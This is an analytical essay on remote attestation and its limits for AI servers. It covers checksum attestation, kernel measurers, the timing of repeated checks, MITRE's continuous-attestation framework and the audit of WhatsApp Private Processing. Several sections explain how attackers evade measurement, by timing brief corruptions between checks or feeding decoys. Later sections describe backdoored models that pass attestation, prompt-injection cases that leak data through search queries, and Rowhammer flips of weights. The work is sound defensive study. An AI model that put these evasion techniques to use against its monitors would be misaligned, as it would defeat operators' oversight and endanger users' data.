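An attacker can run an altered checksum program while it reads a clean copy of itself stored elsewhere. Seshadri and colleagues anticipated this "memory copy attack" and included details of the processor's state in the checksum, so that running or reading from the wrong place would require extra instructions. Processors keep recent translations from program addresses to physical memory in small caches, often with separate ones for instructions and data. An attacker can still evade the check by making the two caches hold different translations for the same address, so that the processor executes altered code there but reads clean bytes. Martignoni, Paleari and Bruschi, in *Conqueror*, list this among the ways researchers found to defeat Pioneer.

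They also point out that Pioneer does not account for an attacker running a hypervisor beneath the operating system. *Pioneer and Virtualization* (2005), a blog post about the original paper, argues that VMware's existing product showed the weakness. According to the post, Seshadri and colleagues considered this attack but dismissed it because of mistaken assumptions about how modern hypervisors work.

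Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009), in *On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices*, published two general attacks, along with specific attacks on SWATT and a related scheme called ICE, and tried them on commercial sensors. Perito and Tsudik identify three weaknesses behind them:

- Some schemes check only the memory that holds programs. Malware can hide in data memory and act by stringing together fragments of the legitimate program, a technique called return-oriented programming.
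- Legitimate code compresses. An attacker can store it in compressed form, use the freed space for malware, and decompress the code as the checksum needs it.
- Some checksums mix their inputs too weakly, so an attacker can correct the result for altered memory cheaply.

Other researchers dispute some of these findings, and designers can fix individual flaws, for example by also checking data memory. The lack of a lower bound is harder to fix. Without one, a checksum that has survived every known attack may still have a faster implementation that nobody has published.

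### Erasing the machine instead of inspecting it

Perito and Tsudik avoid the need to detect malware by removing it. They fill the device's entire memory with random data, check that the data is there, and then install fresh software. For a device with n bits of writable memory, the basic protocol has four steps:

1. The verifier sends n random bits, which the device writes over its whole memory.
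2. The device reads the bits back and returns them.
3. The verifier sends the new program.
4. The device acknowledges it or returns a checksum.

The proof is a counting argument. If malware keeps 100 bits of memory, only n − 100 bits remain to store n random ones. The malware must in effect guess the other 100, and it succeeds with a probability of at most 1 in 2^100. A faster processor or a better algorithm doesn't help, because random data doesn't compress. Perito and Tsudik can therefore claim unconditional security, which no timing scheme of the period could. However, n bits have to travel in each direction. The device can instead return a short value computed from the stored data, but the guarantee then depends on cryptographic assumptions.

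*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) specifies that at some step of a successful run of the protocol, the device's entire writable memory equals a value the verifier also holds. This property covers only that step, so malware could return through the network afterwards if the new software had the same security hole as the old.

Perito and Tsudik assume that the device has a fixed amount of memory, that a small piece of read-only memory holds the routines that send and receive the data, that nobody has modified the hardware, and that the device gets no outside help during the protocol. The last assumption matters because malware that can send the random bits to an accomplice and fetch them back later never has to give up its own space. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) weaken this assumption in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation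 requirements*. They prove three protocols secure even when an accomplice helps, provided that communication with the accomplice is relatively slow.

### Limiting time and memory together

An attacker can use extra memory if an attestation scheme limits only time, or extra computation if it limits only memory. *Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally* (Gligor and Woo, 2019) presents a method meant to prevent both. The method either leaves the machine with all the content the verifier chose and nothing else, or reveals to the verifier that unaccounted-for content exists. It uses no secrets or trusted hardware module, and it assumes no limit on the attacker's computing power.

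The verifier asks the machine to evaluate a randomly chosen polynomial whose coefficients include the contents of its memory. For a toy version, take a memory of three words, 3, 1 and 4, and calculate with remainders after division by 97. The verifier picks the random number x = 10:

```
correct memory:  3x² + 1x + 4 = 314, remainder 23
altered memory:  3x² + 5x + 4 = 354, remainder 63
```

Two different polynomials of this size can agree for at most two of the 97 possible values of x, so altered memory gives the wrong answer for at least 95 of them. With realistic word sizes, the chance of agreement is tiny. This limit follows from algebra, so it holds however much computing power the attacker has.

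The attacker could still keep the correct words somewhere and evaluate the polynomial from those. Gligor and Woo prove that, in a simplified model of a real processor, their way of evaluating the polynomials is optimal in space and time together, so malware that occupies any memory has to exceed the space limit or the time limit. Pioneer had no proof of this kind.

The proof applies to a real machine only if the model fits that machine. Gligor and Woo require a trusted local verifier, an outside source of true random numbers, and the specifications of the machine's chipset and device controllers. The word "unconditionally" in their title means that the proof doesn't assume secrets, trusted modules or a limit on the attacker's computing power, but it still depends on the three requirements above.

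### Do the assumptions hold for an AI server?

The schemes for embedded devices suit sensors with a few kilobytes of memory. A server that runs a large language model has many processor cores, several accelerators (chips such as GPUs that do most of the model's arithmetic), large drives and a fast network connection.

| Assumption | Schemes that need it | Networked server with accelerators |
|---|---|---|
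| No outside help during the check | SWATT, Pioneer, Perito and Tsudik | Fails on a normal data-centre network |
| Slow contact with any accomplice | Bursuc and colleagues | Doubtful, because neighbouring servers have fast links |
| Exact processor speed and memory delay known | SWATT, Pioneer | Difficult, because modern processors vary their speed |
| One processor without multithreading | Pioneer | Fails |
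| No malicious firmware on peripheral devices | Pioneer | Unsafe to assume |
| Protected read-only routines that can overwrite all storage | Perito and Tsudik | Not a standard feature |
| Full specifications of the chipset and controllers | Gligor and Woo | Rarely available for accelerators |

An operator could practically fill a server's memory and drives with random data and read it back once, when putting the server into service. For a server with 32 terabytes of memory and drives in total and a connection that carries 100 gigabits per second, sending the data would take about 43 minutes, and reading it back would take as long again. It is harder to account for every place that can store code, including the firmware chips of each accelerator, drive and network card. Malware in a single network card could survive the procedure and reinfect the server when the new software starts.

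Whether the machine can be isolated during the check depends on who is checking it. Seshadri and colleagues suggest connecting it to the verifier with a single cable, or configuring the network switches so that its packets can reach only the verifier. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a survey, concludes that the device and its verifier should be no more than one network hop apart. Data centre staff can arrange this, but a customer who sends prompts from another country would have to trust the operator's word that they had done it. These methods could help an operator start from a clean machine, but they cannot give a remote user independent evidence that it was clean.

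### Moving the measurer out of reach

A hypervisor can inspect a virtual machine's memory without running any code inside it. Earlier versions of the kernel measurer that Thomas and colleagues use worked this way, running in a separate virtual machine on the Xen hypervisor with read-only access to the inspected machine's memory. No rootkit in the inspected kernel could falsify the data the measurer received.

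The current version gets its data from small programs that run inside the kernel it is checking, so a specially written rootkit could feed it false data. Thomas and colleagues give practical reasons for the change: Linux now seldom runs on Xen, there are many competing hypervisors to support, and many Linux machines run without a hypervisor. They recommend a new version that checks the kernel from outside, using a widely available hypervisor.

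A measurer can read genuine data and still misinterpret it. A hypervisor sees numbered pages of memory, so to find the list of running programs, for example, it has to assume how the kernel organises its records. Litty, Lagar Cavilla and Lie explain in *Hypervisor Support for Identifying Covertly Executing Binaries* that a rootkit can exploit these assumptions. It can move data away from the location the hypervisor monitors, or alter the kernel to bypass the monitored code. Their own system, Patagonix, relies instead on how the hardware behaves, and identifies programs from the code the processor executes in memory. It can therefore detect malicious code injected into a running program even if the file on disk is intact.

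A separate processor, such as one on an expansion card, can also read a server's memory without depending on the server's hypervisor. But memory alone doesn't show which instructions the main processor is executing. A card that finds a clean copy of the kernel at the expected address may have found a decoy, as in the memory copy attack on Pioneer.

Confidential computing also prevents inspection by a hypervisor, because the isolation that keeps a cloud provider out of a confidential virtual machine's memory stops the hypervisor from searching that memory for rootkits. Thomas and colleagues note that Linux is just as vulnerable to malicious input and rootkits inside such a machine as outside one. A measurer would have to run inside the protected machine, with some other barrier between it and the kernel.

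### Who measures the measurer?

If the measurer moves into a hypervisor, something has to check the hypervisor too. The boot loader can measure the hypervisor, the firmware can measure the boot loader, and a small piece of unchangeable code can measure the firmware. A machine has finitely many components, so this chain must either stop at a component that nothing measures or loop back on itself.

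Having two components check each other is not enough to reveal a compromise that came before the first check. In the system by Thomas and colleagues, IMA, which is part of the kernel, checks the kernel measurer's file before the measurer runs, and the measurer then checks the kernel. If either is sound, it may expose a change to the other. But if the attacker controls both, each reports the other as sound, and the evidence is consistent.

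Thomas and colleagues analysed their design with a tool that searches for every sequence of corruptions and repairs that would escape detection. The tool assumes that a measurer always detects a compromised target unless the measurer or the kernel it runs on is compromised, in which case the attacker can choose what evidence it produces. When they let the attacker corrupt any component at any time, the tool found successful attacks. They then excluded attacks on the firmware, because nothing beneath it in the design could detect them.

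A designer can still choose where the chain stops. Some processors support late launch, which suspends all running software and starts a small measured program in isolation, so the firmware and operating system that ran earlier don't have to be sound. The chain then ends in the processor. Gligor and Woo instead end it with the verifier and the hardware's specifications. Both choices still require trusting the hardware, and Perito and Tsudik remark that one could easily prove software attestation impossible against an attacker who modifies the hardware. But a few thousand lines of unchangeable code are far easier to examine than an operating system with millions, and an attacker who gets in over the network cannot rewrite them.

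## What can an attacker change between two checks?

An attacker who controls a machine can change any of its software or data between two checks. A measurement describes the machine only at the moment it is taken, so the next check does not detect tampering that the attacker has already undone. Such tampering is called a transient corruption. A component can also change at any point between measurement and use, a period called the check-to-use gap.

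### A clean launch and the days after it

Many AI services check only once. NVIDIA describes the attestation handshake for its confidential-computing systems as "typically a one-time startup event". Its verification service compares signed reports from the GPU and the main processor with reference values. If they match, the operator can release secrets, including the key that decrypts the model, into the confidential virtual machine. Later requests involve no attestation, so it adds no delay to them.

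Suppose the operator launches such a machine on Monday and customers are still sending prompts on Friday. The check-to-use gap for Friday's prompts is four days. If an attacker exploits a bug in the inference program on Tuesday, the model key is already inside the machine and Monday's report stays valid. The launch check still rules out tampering with the measured files before launch, so an attacker who can't change those files has to break in again after every restart.

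### Repeated attestation as a game

Thomas and colleagues treat attestation as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker can corrupt and repair components, and the defender chooses the order in which to measure them. The attacker wins a round if the verifier accepts the machine while it is corrupted. Otherwise, the defender wins.

Under these rules, an attacker who corrupts the machine for an hour and repairs it before the round begins does not win. Thomas and colleagues accept this because they think it is infeasible to establish that a machine has always been sound. They want to show that no attacker has a foothold just before a sensitive operation. That suits a server that hands over a confidential document once a day. An AI server that answers prompts continuously has no single operation to check before, so its operator must attest before every prompt or let some prompts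 run without a fresh check.

One test system passes emails from a restricted network to a more open one. Separate programs receive, rewrite, filter and export each message, and configuration files set the rules for rewriting and filtering. An attacker who replaced one of those files could let confidential text through.

The order of measurement matters here. Suppose the attacker already controls the kernel, and the measurer checks the configuration file before the kernel:

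1. The measurer hashes the file, which is still the approved one.
2. The attacker uses the corrupted kernel to put a malicious file in its place.
3. The attacker repairs the kernel.
4. The measurer checks the kernel and finds nothing wrong.

Both measurements are accurate, yet the verifier accepts a machine with a malicious configuration. If the measurer checks the kernel first, it finds the corruption. To avoid detection, the attacker must leave the kernel intact until that check passes, then corrupt it before the measurer reaches the file. Thomas and colleagues consider this much harder, because an attacker can repair a kernel quickly but needs time to corrupt one. They therefore measure each component before the components that depend on it, so only a very recent corruption can mislead the verifier.

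### What the checks cost and what they caught

Thomas and colleagues built the system on a four-core desktop computer running Linux, with an emulated TPM. Over 100 runs, one attestation took 5.48 seconds on average, and the kernel measurement accounted for 5.05 of those. They then compared the machine's performance without attestation and with attestation at different intervals:

| Workload | No attestation | Every 60 s | Every 30 s | Every 15 s | Cost at 15 s |
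|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails processed in ten minutes | 84,060 | 83,328 | 83,040 | 82,956 | 1.3% fewer |
| Time to compile the Linux kernel | 775.5 s | 777.7 s | 786.7 s | 793.6 s | 2.3% longer |
| Web requests served per second | 9,846 | 9,828 | 9,775 | 9,652 | 2.0% fewer |

The paper's summary column lists 0.7% for the web server, but that matches the drop at 30-second intervals. Either way, the drop is small enough that an operator could reasonably accept it. The figures don't include the delay of a physical TPM, and a large server with drivers for many accelerators might need a longer kernel scan.

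In security tests, Thomas and colleagues replaced each of the email programs with a malicious version. Attestation detected the changes they left in place, and IMA, the Linux module that hashes files, refused to start the altered programs. When the team used a corrupted kernel to replace the SELinux access policy, a separate measurement of the policy detected the replacement. They did not try to replay old evidence or forge a signature, and relied on the design's nonce and sealed key to prevent both.

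The kernel test was fairly easy for the kernel measurer to pass. The malicious module it caught came from a kit that Invary, a security company, wrote to test its own integrity sensor. The module hijacks one system call, which is the type of change such sensors look for. Frequent checks don't help if the attacker uses a corrupted kernel to disable IMA, which the tests showed is possible, and replaces the measurer with a dummy, because every later attestation would then pass.

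### The odds of catching a brief visit

Suppose a measurer checks a server every 15 seconds, and an attacker alters the kernel for 3 seconds at a random moment and then restores it. Suppose also that each measurement is instant and never misses a change. The chance that a check falls within the 3 seconds is:

```
3 / 15 = 0.20
```

The attacker therefore escapes with a probability of 0.80 on each visit. Over ten independent visits, the chance that the measurer catches at least one is:

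```
1 − 0.80^10 = 1 − 0.107 = 0.893
```

An 89% chance of detection looks reassuring, but on average the attacker completes four visits before the one that the measurer catches. A single visit may be enough to copy a key, which the attacker keeps after the repair. Longer intervals lower the odds quickly:

| Time between checks | One 3-second visit | Ten independent visits |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 20% | 89% |
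| 30 seconds | 10% | 65% |
| 60 seconds | 5% | 40% |
| Startup only | 0% | 0% |

Several assumptions behind these figures are unrealistic. For example, visits may not be independent. If the attacker returns exactly every 30 seconds, each visit falls at the same point in the 15-second cycle, so the measurer has a 20% chance of catching all ten visits and otherwise catches none.

Measurement also takes time. A five-second kernel scan reads structures one after another. A 3-second change to one structure still has a 20% chance of being present when the scan reaches it, but an attacker inside the kernel could track the scan's progress and restore each structure just before the scan reads it. Measurement can also miss changes because a measurer examines only what its designers thought to include.

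The least realistic assumption is that the attacker strikes at random times. If checks run every 15 seconds on a fixed schedule, an attacker can start one second after each check and finish one second before the next, staying in control for 13 of every 15 seconds without the measurer ever detecting it.

The verifier can make its checks unpredictable by running them at random times. If the gaps between checks follow an exponential distribution with an average of 15 seconds, the chance of catching a change that lasts 3 seconds is about 18%, and knowing when earlier checks happened doesn't help the attacker predict the next one. But the attacker may still detect a check as it begins. In the system that Thomas and colleagues built, each request arrives over the network and starts a new process on the machine. An attacker in the kernel can see both events and may have time to repair the kernel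 before the scan reaches the altered part.

### Attackers that the study leaves out

Thomas and colleagues exclude attackers who can time a kernel corruption to the attestation schedule and complete it in the few seconds between the start of an attestation and the end of the operation that relies on it. They acknowledge that measuring lower layers first would be pointless against such an attacker, but call the exclusion quite reasonable because corrupting a kernel takes craftsmanship and therefore time.

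That reasoning works for an attacker's first break-in but not for later ones. Finding a kernel bug and writing a program to exploit it may take months. Once the program exists, the attacker can run it from a script at any time, perhaps in well under a second. The assumption is sensible for common malware, whose makers don't know the attestation schedule, but optimistic for a group that wants a particular company's model and has already been on the machine.

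Thomas and colleagues also exclude attackers who prepare for the specific measurer, which they say is necessary only because of limits in the software available to them. With both kinds of attacker excluded, along with attacks on the firmware and changes to the security policies that don't first corrupt the kernel, their analysis tool found no way to escape detection. Loosening any one of these restrictions would let an attacker go undetected.

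One proposed design would protect the measurer inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD's SEV-SNP supports up to four privilege levels for such a machine's memory. The kernel could run at one level and the measurer at another, where it could read the kernel's memory but not change it. Separate page tables would keep the kernel out of the measurer's own memory. A corrupted kernel then could not falsify the data or alter the result. Nobody has built this design, and it would not stop an attacker who repairs the kernel before the next check.

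Another rule in the study reduces how much needs repeated measurement. The email system starts a new process for each message and ends it afterwards, so a malicious message can corrupt only the process that handles it. Services that must keep running while they handle untrusted input need repeated inspection. A language-model server is one of these, because reloading a large model for each prompt would be far too slow. The study's measurer re-examines only the kernel's memory, so an operator who copied the design for an AI server would have no check on the inference program while it runs.

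### Recording the path a program takes

Control-flow attestation can catch some attacks that periodic checks miss. It records the jumps a program makes as it runs, so even a diversion of a few milliseconds leaves a trace. It also addresses attacks that leave the code, and therefore its hash, unchanged. *On the Verification of Control Flow Attestation Evidence* (2024) explains that an attacker can use a memory bug, such as a buffer overflow, to make a program run its own instructions in the wrong order.

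Take a program that makes payments:

```
1  read the payment request
2  if "approved" is yes, go to 3; otherwise go to 4
3  send the payment, then go to 5
4  refuse the payment, then go to 5
5  write a log entry
```

The control-flow graph contains every path the program may take, as *ScaRR* (2018) defines it, and an execution path is the one it takes on a particular run. This program has two valid paths, 1-2-3-5 and 1-2-4-5. The verifier compares the recorded path with them:

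| What the attacker changes | Recorded path | What the verifier can tell |
|---|---|---|
| A stored address, so that the program skips the approval test | 1-3-5 | The path is invalid |
| The value of "approved", from no to yes | 1-2-3-5 | The path is valid, but wrong for this request |
| The account number on an approved payment | 1-2-3-5 | Nothing, because an honest run takes the same path |

The verifier can catch the change to "approved" only if it can determine which valid path the request should have produced. *LO-FAT* (2017), a scheme that records the path in hardware, is designed to detect attacks of this type. It also covers corrupted loop counters, which make a program repeat a step too many or too few times.

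The change to the account number is a data-only attack. *C-FLAT* (2016), an early control-flow scheme, places such attacks outside its scope, and gives the example of an attacker who redirects a data pointer to a private key. It would also miss changes to model weights in memory, since an inference program performs much the same steps whatever the weights are. *ReCFA* (2021) lists several later schemes that do cover data. One of these, LiteHAX, extends a hardware scheme to data-only attacks, and others include a program's inputs in the signed evidence.

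The amount of evidence is a practical problem. A device can combine all its jumps into one hash, but the verifier then needs the hash of every valid path. A program with 20 yes-or-no decisions in a row has 2^20 paths, more than a million. *Efficient Control Flow Attestation by Speculating on Control Flow Path Representations* (2025) notes that a wrong hash also doesn't show where the program went. Recent schemes therefore log every jump in full, and one of them, SpecCFA, shortens the log by replacing common sequences with small symbols.

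Control-flow attestation also reports a diversion without preventing it. *HPCCFA* (2026) contrasts it with control-flow integrity, a family of protections that block certain diversions as they happen. The paper also describes a scheme that detects attacks on enclaves (isolated parts of a program) and includes a way to stop a compromised enclave from leaking data. Many control-flow attestation schemes are for small embedded devices, and a record of the main processor's jumps doesn't cover the calculations on a GPU.

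### MITRE's framework for continuous attestation

On 16 July 2026, MITRE (2026) released a draft framework for public review that would make repeated checks a normal part of confidential computing. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, organise the evidence into layers:

| Layer | What it covers | When the checks run |
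|---|---|---|
| Platform | Hardware and firmware | Mainly at boot |
| Image | The kernel, containers and model files | At boot and when containers start or change |
| Runtime | The running kernel and programs | Every 60 seconds by default |

Runtime checks on the kernel include hashing its system call table and comparing its loaded modules with an approved list. To check programs, sensors record new processes, outgoing connections and system call patterns, and compare them with an expected profile. If the machine fails a check, the key service withdraws the keys the machine needs to read its data. Spina and colleagues recommend replacing a failed machine instead of repairing it. They also count it as a failure if no evidence arrives for twice the normal interval (two minutes by default), and the machine then loses its trusted status.

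These rules would greatly improve on a single check at startup. An attacker who makes a lasting change that the sensors can see would normally have about a minute before detection. The program's identity credentials may remain usable a little longer, since the framework recommends that they expire after at most two to three intervals. Suppose the attacker changes the program just after a check, and the program renews a three-minute credential just before the next one. Unless the operator revokes that credential, it remains usable for up to four minutes after the attack.

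An attacker can still avoid the checks by keeping visits brief. At the default interval, a 3-second visit at a random moment has only a 5% chance of overlapping a check. The policy on intervals requires operators to publish the interval, but neither requires nor recommends varying it. It does recommend letting verifiers request immediate checks, which they could do at random times.

A supplier can comply with the framework without repeating its checks. Spina and colleagues define a "Hardware" profile that covers only the platform and a "Workload" profile that adds the image. Only the "Full" profile includes the runtime layer. A customer therefore has to ask which profile a supplier uses, and the framework requires suppliers to disclose the active layers.

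The framework also places the component that evaluates the evidence inside or next to the protected environment, and only its signed verdict leaves. This keeps private data in and avoids sending gigabytes of kernel memory over the network every minute, but the verdict then comes from the machine that may be compromised. The component can run in a container beside the application, but containers on one machine normally share a kernel, so an attacker who controls that kernel could change the verdict. Running it at a higher privilege level, which the framework also permits, is much safer. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that a tampered component could sign false passes. They recommend measuring its configuration and keeping a public log of verdicts, which would expose later alterations but not verdicts that were false when signed.

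MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026) considers an attacker who swaps a program after it is measured but before it runs, the simplest form of the check-to-use gap. The proposed defence, which ties the measured hash to the user's connection, seems not to address this threat. A hash taken before the swap still describes the old program, so tying it to a connection doesn't reveal the new one.

The documents describe other blind spots. The basic kernel checks miss attackers who divert kernel functions through Linux's own tracing features, and suppliers who don't check for this must say so. The program sensors miss attackers who stay within the expected profile or hide stolen data in permitted connections. Data-only attacks are out of scope. MITRE's example is changing a flag that marks a user as an administrator.

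Some of the people who wrote the framework also have a commercial interest in runtime checks. The threat model lists Invary's kernel monitor as an example defence against rootkits. Invary's chief executive co-wrote the framework, and his company's product uses technology licensed exclusively from the NSA, according to Rogers (2026), in *MITRE's New Continuous Remote Attestation Framework for the AI Era*. Three people worked on both the framework and the study by Thomas and colleagues, so the two do not independently support the same approach. MITRE leaves testing the listed defences on a working implementation to future work.

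## What does the measurement of an AI system leave out?

A measurement leaves out anything that enters the system after the machine has computed the hash, and it does not describe how the measured parts will behave. Operators can narrow the first gap by measuring more files, but the extra measurements still won't show how those parts will behave.

WhatsApp's Private Processing is a good example of the first gap because Meta has published the design and outside auditors have published the faults they found. The service runs language models on Meta's servers to summarise unread messages, suggest wording and answer questions. WhatsApp encrypts messages between users' phones so that Meta can't read them, and Meta designed Private Processing to keep them private while a model processes them on its servers. The design therefore has to keep out Meta itself, as the operator of the machines, along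 with other attackers.

### How the phone checks the server

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), in its version of October 2026, describes confidential virtual machines on AMD processors with SEV-SNP. The ones that run the models also use NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Each virtual machine starts in stages:

1. The AMD Secure Processor computes the launch measurement, which covers the usual components, from the virtual firmware to the initial ramdisk.
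2. The initial ramdisk hashes the main file system and compares the result with a value stored in the ramdisk.
3. If there is a GPU, the virtual machine requests a signed report of its firmware and configuration, compares the report with NVIDIA's reference values, and shuts down if they differ.
4. Software in the main file system checks the hashes of the containers, models and system prompts that the host supplies.

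The launch measurement directly covers only the components in the first stage. It covers later files through a chain of checks, as in an ordinary measured boot.

When a phone connects, it sends a nonce. The virtual machine creates a new key pair and requests an SEV-SNP report. It puts two hashes in the report's field for the caller's data, one of its public key and one of a bundle of supporting evidence that includes the nonce. The phone checks the report, the nonce, the key and the firmware version. It also checks that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has signed the hashes of the software for a public log. If any check fails, the phone closes the connection before sending any messages.

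The log replaces a fixed list of reference values. Meta releases a new base image about once a week, so a phone can't hold the right hashes in advance. The phone checks only that Meta has registered them in the log, where others can see them. Meta gives researchers the binaries but keeps the models and system prompts private, so a user gets evidence that the server runs a registered model, but most outsiders can't examine that model. Meta acknowledges that the log is a simple list. It has no Merkle tree, a structure of linked hashes that would help outsiders detect altered entries, so users have to trust Cloudflare to keep it honestly.

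### What the auditors found

Before launching WhatsApp Private Processing, Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to look for faults. Six consultants spent February 2025 on the review, with full access to the source code. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) describe 28 issues, eight of high severity, in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*. A separate audit by the security company NCC Group listed 21 issues, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

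Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* describes two high-severity issues involving data that the measurement did not cover. In one of them, the virtual machine was measured before it loaded a file of environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. One such variable in Linux makes programs load extra code. A malicious insider could have used it to run their own code, such as code that copies every user's messages to a secret server, and the measurement would still have been correct.

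Meta now accepts only a fixed set of variables. Each value can have at most 50 characters, which must be letters, digits, dots, underscores or dashes. A value can't contain a slash, so it can't give the full path of a malicious file. The settings remain outside the measurement, and the protection comes from measured code that rejects dangerous ones.

The other unmeasured data were the ACPI tables, which tell an operating system what hardware it has and how to use it. In a virtual machine, these tables come from the hypervisor. A malicious hypervisor could have described a fake device in them, and the operating system would have given that device access to protected memory. Meta fixed this by including a hash of the expected tables in the launch measurement. Its boot loader compares the tables it receives with that hash, so altered tables fail the comparison. An attacker can't replace the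 hash without changing the launch measurement.

A third issue was how the phone checked the version of AMD's firmware. Researchers have published ways to extract encryption keys from old versions, so the phone required a minimum version. But it read the version from the attestation report, which the firmware itself fills in, so compromised old firmware could report a newer version. Phones now compare the report with the version numbers in AMD's certificate for the chip's signing key. That key depends partly on the firmware's version numbers, so old firmware can't produce the key for a newer version.

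The reports also lacked a nonce, a random value that shows a report is fresh. An attacker who broke into one virtual machine once could have copied its report and connection keys, then used both on a fake server anywhere, indefinitely. Meta now includes a nonce from the phone's opening message in each report, so an old report doesn't match a new connection. A nonce alone doesn't prevent an attacker from diverting a live connection.

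Finally, the phone accepted reports from any genuine AMD processor, whether or not it belonged to Meta. Someone who used physical methods to extract the signing key from their own processor could have forged reports that phones would accept. Meta has only partly fixed this. It now records each server's hardware identity when it first sees the server, watches for unexpected changes, and publishes a digest of each processor's certificate in Cloudflare's log. Hess and colleagues point out that this doesn't establish where a processor came from or whether someone had already tampered with it. An administrator who records reference values on an already compromised machine has a similar problem. Meta plans to add cryptographic proof of each host's identity.

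The other three high-severity issues were closely related. The virtual machines that ran the models did not verify the GPU's attestation, and phones did not check which section of the log a proof came from. Meta fixed both. The third issue, which Meta has partly fixed, was that outsiders could not rebuild the virtual machine images from source code to confirm what the registered hashes stood for.

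Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues, partly fixed four and left eight unfixed. Trail of Bits rated all eight as low or informational severity. Of the high-severity issues, Meta fixed six and partly fixed two. The auditors found no sign that Meta could read users' messages during processing. They did not attempt physical attacks or review AMD's and NVIDIA's firmware, so their result depends on both companies' hardware working as promised.

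One of the less severe findings was that the check on the model and prompt files could fail without stopping the service, which would then have run on unverified files. Meta changed the start-up sequence so that a failed check now prevents the service from starting.

### Which parts a hash can usefully cover

A hash is useful to a verifier only if somebody can supply a reference value beforehand. This is feasible for a file that stays the same for weeks and serves every user, but not for text that differs with every request.

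| Part | Can a hash usefully cover it? | Private Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Inference code | Yes, and operators who use attestation usually measure it | Measured and logged |
| Accelerator firmware | Yes, if the accelerator supports attestation and somebody verifies the report | Verified since the audit |
| Model weights | Yes, but some operators don't measure them | Measured and logged, but private |
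| System prompt | Yes, but an operator has to add it deliberately | Measured and logged, but private |
| Tools | Yes for local programs, no for services on other machines | Web search relies on outside companies |
| Retrieved documents | Only for a fixed collection | Web results have no reference value |
| Conversation state | No, because it differs for every user | The phone sends it with each request |

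Weights need measuring because altered weights change the model's answers and because some file formats can run code on the server that loads them. Meta originally stored Private Processing's models in Python's "pickle" format, which allows this. It has since moved to a format that holds only numbers, so a malicious weights file can no longer take over the program that opens it. The digests for private files still don't record how the files are arranged. Meta left this issue open, reasoning that those files contain no code.

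A system prompt is short and easy to hash, and changing it is much easier than training a new model. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) notes that Cloudflare's log includes hashes of the prompts. Meta also logs a list of trending topics and the thresholds for its integrity checks. A hash can therefore cover data that changes often, if every user gets the same data and the operator registers each new version.

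Tools are harder to measure when they run on someone else's machine. The virtual machine can measure the program that sends a query to a search engine, but the search engine's operator can change the results at any time. The same is true when an agent calls a bank or a booking service.

A server could hash each web page it retrieves and sign a record of the hash. The record would help an investigator find out later which page misled the model, but it would not help a verifier decide whether to trust the page, because nobody has approved a correct hash for a page the model has just found. A company's own manuals are an exception if the company prepares the collection once, because it can then hash the whole collection as it would a model.

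Private Processing avoids the problem of conversation state by keeping none between requests. The phone stores the conversation and sends the history each time, so it doesn't need evidence from the server about a stored copy. An agent with long-term memory on a server can't avoid the problem so easily. Signing its saved entries would not expose a false entry that the agent wrote after reading a malicious document.

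### A correct hash on a harmful model

Suppose someone poisons a model's training data so that the model behaves normally until a prompt contains a secret phrase. The publisher doesn't notice and publishes the finished file's hash as the reference value. Every server that loads the backdoored model then passes attestation, and a server that loaded a clean version would fail.

The verifier can't tell from a model's hash whether the model has a backdoor. Someone has to test the model to learn how it behaves, and attestation can then show that a server loaded the tested file. This is useful because an operator could otherwise submit one model for testing and run another.

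A test can miss a backdoor. Suppose its trigger is a sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10^16 possible sequences, and a tester who tried a million per second would need more than 300 years to try them all. Testers can search in more efficient ways, but failing to find a trigger doesn't prove that none exists.

Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, separate attestation of the platform from attestation of behaviour. They argue that attesting the platform effectively attests behaviour too for a program with fixed code and a deterministic path, but not for an AI agent, whose path emerges from its reasoning. The distinction is useful, but the explanation gives too much weight to determinism. An operator can remove the deliberate randomness by making a model always pick its most likely next word. Even then, nobody could list the model's actions in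 advance, because they would depend on prompts and documents that don't exist yet. Ordinary deterministic programs also surprise their developers when they receive unexpected input.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, and the model follows them. Suppose a user asks an attested assistant to summarise a group chat, and one message tells the assistant to describe a scam as a safe investment. The program processes the chat exactly as its code specifies, and the summary recommends the scam. The weights, code and system prompt all still match their reference values, so a fresh quote would be just as valid after the attack as before it.

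Meta answers this threat by limiting where information can go. It states in its threat model that features built on Private Processing share no data with anyone else, so an injected instruction can't expose messages to outsiders. This defence works well for a summary shown only on the user's phone, but it doesn't make the summary accurate.

It doesn't fully apply to web search, which the same white paper describes. When a question needs current information, the model writes a search query from the prompt and relevant parts of the conversation. The query leaves the protected virtual machine as readable text and passes through Meta's ordinary infrastructure to a search company. Meta allows up to five queries per prompt, each up to 100 characters long.

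A malicious web page in the first set of results might instruct the model to include private details in its next query. The page's author would not normally see that query, but Meta and the search company would both handle it, and Private Processing has to keep Meta out. Meta cites prompt injection as one reason for limiting the number of queries. It also removes the user's identity from searches, shows users the exact queries and lets them turn the feature off. These measures limit the damage, but attestation would not reveal such a leak because the measured software allows searches.

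### Weights altered in memory

A server normally hashes a weights file and then copies the weights into GPU memory. If the copy changes, the file on disk still has the right hash. An attacker who controls the inference program can write new values to the copy, but some attacks don't need that control.

Rowhammer is an attack on memory chips, which store bits as small electric charges in rows of cells. Repeatedly reading one row disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows. If enough charge leaks before the chip's regular refresh restores it, a bit flips. An attacker can therefore change data they have no permission to write by running a program that repeatedly reads nearby rows.

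A flip's effect depends on its position. A common 32-bit format for weights uses one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent and 23 for a fraction. For a weight of 0.5, flipping the highest exponent bit gives:

```
original:  exponent 01111110 = 126   weight = 2^(126 − 127) = 0.5
flipped:   exponent 11111110 = 254   weight = 2^(254 − 127) ≈ 1.7 × 10^38
```

Flipping the lowest fraction bit would have changed the weight only to about 0.50000006.

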